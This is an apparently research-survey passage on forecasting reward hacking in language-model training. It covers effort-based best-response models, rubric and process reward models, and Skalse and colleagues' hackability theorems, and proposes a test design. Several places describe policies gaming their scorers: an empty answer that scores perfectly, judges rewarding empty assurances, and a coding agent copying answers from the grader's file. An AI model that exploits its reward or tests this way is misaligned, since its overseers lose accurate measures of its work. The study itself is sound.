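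The weight a reward model gives a feature can be hard to measure. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models from the inside, found a direction in a Skywork reward model's internal activity that corresponds to confident writing. Pushing the activity in that direction raised the score. But when Nadaf gave the model pairs of texts that differed in confidence, it scored the more confident ones lower. There were only two pairs, so the second result could easily be wrong. Still, the two methods would have given an analyst opposite signs for the weight on confidence.

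The analyst also chooses the list of dimensions. Wang and Huang accept this and reply that their results hold for any list, provided the scorer leaves something out. The direction they predict does hold, but the numbers change with the list. Suppose another analyst splits conciseness into "no repetition" and "no digressions", with a true weight of 0.5 each. The forecast for the two together falls from 8% of the effort to 4%, though the agent and the scorer haven't changed.

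### Could it foresee an empty answer?

The effort model rules out what happened with the Qwen process reward model, where a single empty sentence got a perfect score. Quality on every dimension is zero with no effort and rises as effort increases, so an empty answer would get the lowest possible score. The agent also always uses its whole effort budget, because more effort always helps.

An analyst could try to repair the best-response model by adding "contains no visible mistakes" as a scored dimension, which is close to what the Qwen model was rewarding. But this breaks the assumption about effort. The easiest way to avoid mistakes is to write almost nothing, so quality on this dimension is highest at zero effort and falls once the policy attempts any mathematics. The analyst could rebuild the model around such a dimension, but would first have to suspect that an empty answer might score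 well.

The effort model predicts that whatever the scorer leaves out will suffer. It would therefore have anticipated a decline in correct final answers, which had no direct influence on the score, but not how or when the decline would happen. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes under-investment in unmeasured quality from exploitation of a learned reward, and advises against pooling them into one rate. The effort model describes the first, but the empty answer is an example of the second.

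Other scorers can reward empty answers too. In rubric-based training, a judge model checks each response against a written list of weighted criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high marks on a criterion to responses with empty assurances or generic safety advice and none of the required content.

The effort model can miss distortion even under a rubric, where the dimensions and their weights are written down. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose the critical criterion has a weight of 5 and takes 6 units of effort, while four minor ones each have a weight of 1.5 and take 1 unit. With 6 units of effort, a policy scores 5 by meeting the critical criterion or 6 by meeting the minor ones. If the rubric's weights are also the person's own, every index is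 1 and the effort model forecasts no distortion. But an answer that misses the critical criterion may still be worthless, and no weighted sum of separate qualities can express that.

### Has anyone tested it?

Apparently no one has yet tested whether the index predicts what a trained policy does. Wang and Huang leave empirical validation to future work. Nadaf's library includes a version of the index, but calculates it from how well a set of test questions covers each dimension rather than from λ and the scorer's weights. Nadaf lists its validation among experiments not yet run. The proposed test is to leave one dimension of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, compute the index, train a policy against the model, and see whether the predicted dimension is the one that gets worse.

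The closest result comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained a policy on medical questions with a strong judge. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's responses to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The paper names factual precision, relevance and conciseness as qualities that can suffer when a rubric doesn't list them.

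The effort model predicts this direction, but so would almost any account of gaming. A real test would record numerical forecasts for several unscored or underweighted dimensions before training, then check whether the dimensions forecast to decline most were the ones that did.

The assumption that the agent acts as if it were optimizing also needs checking, and Wang and Huang propose a standard test from economics. If an agent chooses to divide its effort in way A when way B was also within its budget, it shouldn't later choose B when A would use less of the budget. An agent that always passes this test is maximizing something, though not necessarily the weighted sum in their formula. Like any best-response forecast, the effort model predicts one outcome per recipe, so it can't reproduce the spread that Deng and colleagues found between repeated runs.

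### What limiting the policies buys

If forecasting is this hard, an engineer might prefer to limit what the policy can do until no harmful exploit is left. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves theorems on how far this can go. It calls a true reward and its proxy hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

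Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no switch between sets of rooms can raise the score and lower the true value, so the pair is unhackable even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

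That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, has an average score of 0.9 and an average true value of 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its score rises to 1 but its true value falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem with an argument that is easier to picture. Wherever the directions that raise the two averages fastest differ, some small step raises one average and lowers the other.

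Limiting the set to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, since small variations remain. The same reasoning applies to a limit on KL divergence, however tight, because every sufficiently small change to the reference policy falls within it. (A real network can't vary every probability independently, so its reachable policies may form a thinner set. Skalse and colleagues give examples of thinner infinite sets that go either way.)

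The prospects are better with a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues state in their second theorem that any true reward then has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this holds only if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, don't all lie on one line. For example, suppose a policy can give only two responses and the list contains policies that give the first one 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. Any reward that isn't constant either rises or falls steadily along that list, so two such rewards rank every pair of policies the same way or every pair in opposite ways.

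The correction matters most for the shortest lists, because two points always lie on a line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) derives unhackability from a comparison of just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under the learned reward. For such a pair, the guarantee means that a run that reaches the optimum will end no worse than it began. It doesn't cover any of the policies along the way, and most runs stop at one of those.

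A short list lets a forecaster check every switch in advance. But the result holds only if the policy can do nothing else, and that assumption fails easily, as it did with the coding agent that copied answers from the grader's file. Hackability is not a forecast either. Skalse and colleagues stress that it is far from a guarantee of hacking, and suggest that future work should consider how likely training is to come across a given sequence of policies.

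### A fair test

A fair test would fit the best-response model's costs to some training runs and then use the model to forecast others. The test would need a learned scorer, such as a process reward model, and an independent measure of quality, such as problems with known answers.

1. Before any training, the analyst lists the exploits the policy might use, with "anything else" as a final category. Scoring shortened answers and sampling the reference policy would help to fill the list.
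2. The analyst trains about ten small reference runs with different KL weights and fits a cost for each exploit.
3. With the costs fixed, the analyst forecasts the gap between score and quality, the main exploit, and the step at which it appears in half the rollouts, for recipes that played no part in the fitting.
4. Each of those recipes runs about ten times. Five runs aren't enough to establish even a typical onset, as Deng and colleagues' comparison showed.

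One way to include the costs is to add them to the formula for the penalized optimum:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(R(y) - c_k)/\beta},$$

where $c_k$ is the fitted cost of exploit k, the one that response y uses, and is zero for honest responses. The KL penalty already accounts for how rare an exploit was at the start. The extra cost stands for anything else that holds the policy back, such as earlier training that discouraged cheating. Letting $c_k$ vary a little from run to run, much as the noisy response model does with applicants' beliefs, would turn a single forecast into a range.

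The formula still does not account for training time. The analyst can add it by lowering β in steps, which gives a series of policies increasingly far from the reference policy, and using the reference runs to estimate how quickly training moves through that series. Where engineers have turned off the penalty, the analyst would have to estimate β too.

The choice of recipes could predetermine the test's result. Deng and colleagues tested their simulator, SimHack, mainly on eight recipes that differ in prompt order, rollouts per prompt and learning rate. None of these affects the penalized optimum, so a best-response model would forecast the same amount of gaming for all eight. Meanwhile, SimHack's published update rule has no term for the KL penalty. A fair set of recipes would vary both the KL weight and the prompt order.

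The KL weights would also have to be large enough to matter. Deng and colleagues used 0.001 and 0.01, at which the KL penalty for even a one-in-a-million exploit is very small compared with the 3 points it earns for passing the tests. Ignoring the rescaling of rewards within each group, the forecast switches away from such an exploit only at a weight of about 0.22. Deng and colleagues plan to release their runs, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours, but the weights are too small for the data to settle the question even for their two loopholes.

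The best-response forecast should be compared with several alternatives. A gradient attack, ideally one that can shorten the policy's own responses, can identify a likely exploit and how much it would raise the score, but not when it will appear. SimHack can forecast timing and the share of rollouts that hack, but to forecast the gap it would need an estimate of how much each exploit raises the score. The simplest alternative is to forecast that every new run will look like the average reference run. Beating a simple forecast isn't guaranteed, as one version of the Kenyan model showed.

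The clearest evidence against the best-response model would be a failure to beat that average on recipes with different KL weights. Costs should matter most in those recipes, and the model makes the risky prediction that gaming goes from rare to nearly universal over a narrow range of weights. If gaming instead rose gradually, or hardly depended on the weight, the fitted costs would describe the reference runs without explaining them.

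It would also count against the model if each new recipe needed its own costs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) changes language-model agents' share of a joint reward, keeps their available information the same, and tests whether their effort follows the predicted boundary. A similar experiment could help check the model by changing only how many points one exploit earns. The fitted cost should then stay the same while the amount of gaming changes.

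If most of the gaming fell under "anything else", the error would come more from missing exploits in the list than from wrong costs. A gradient attack that had found the missing exploit would then better predict the direction of the gaming, even if it badly overstated how often the policy would use that exploit. If changing the prompt order altered the final amount of gaming as much as changing the KL weight did, refining the costs would not help, because the path of training would matter as much as the optimum.

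Poor timing alone would be less damaging, since the clock is an addition to the theory. A best-response model that got the size and the exploit right but the onset wrong could still help engineers choose a scorer or a KL weight. They couldn't use it to decide when to stop a run, and a simulator would be better for that.
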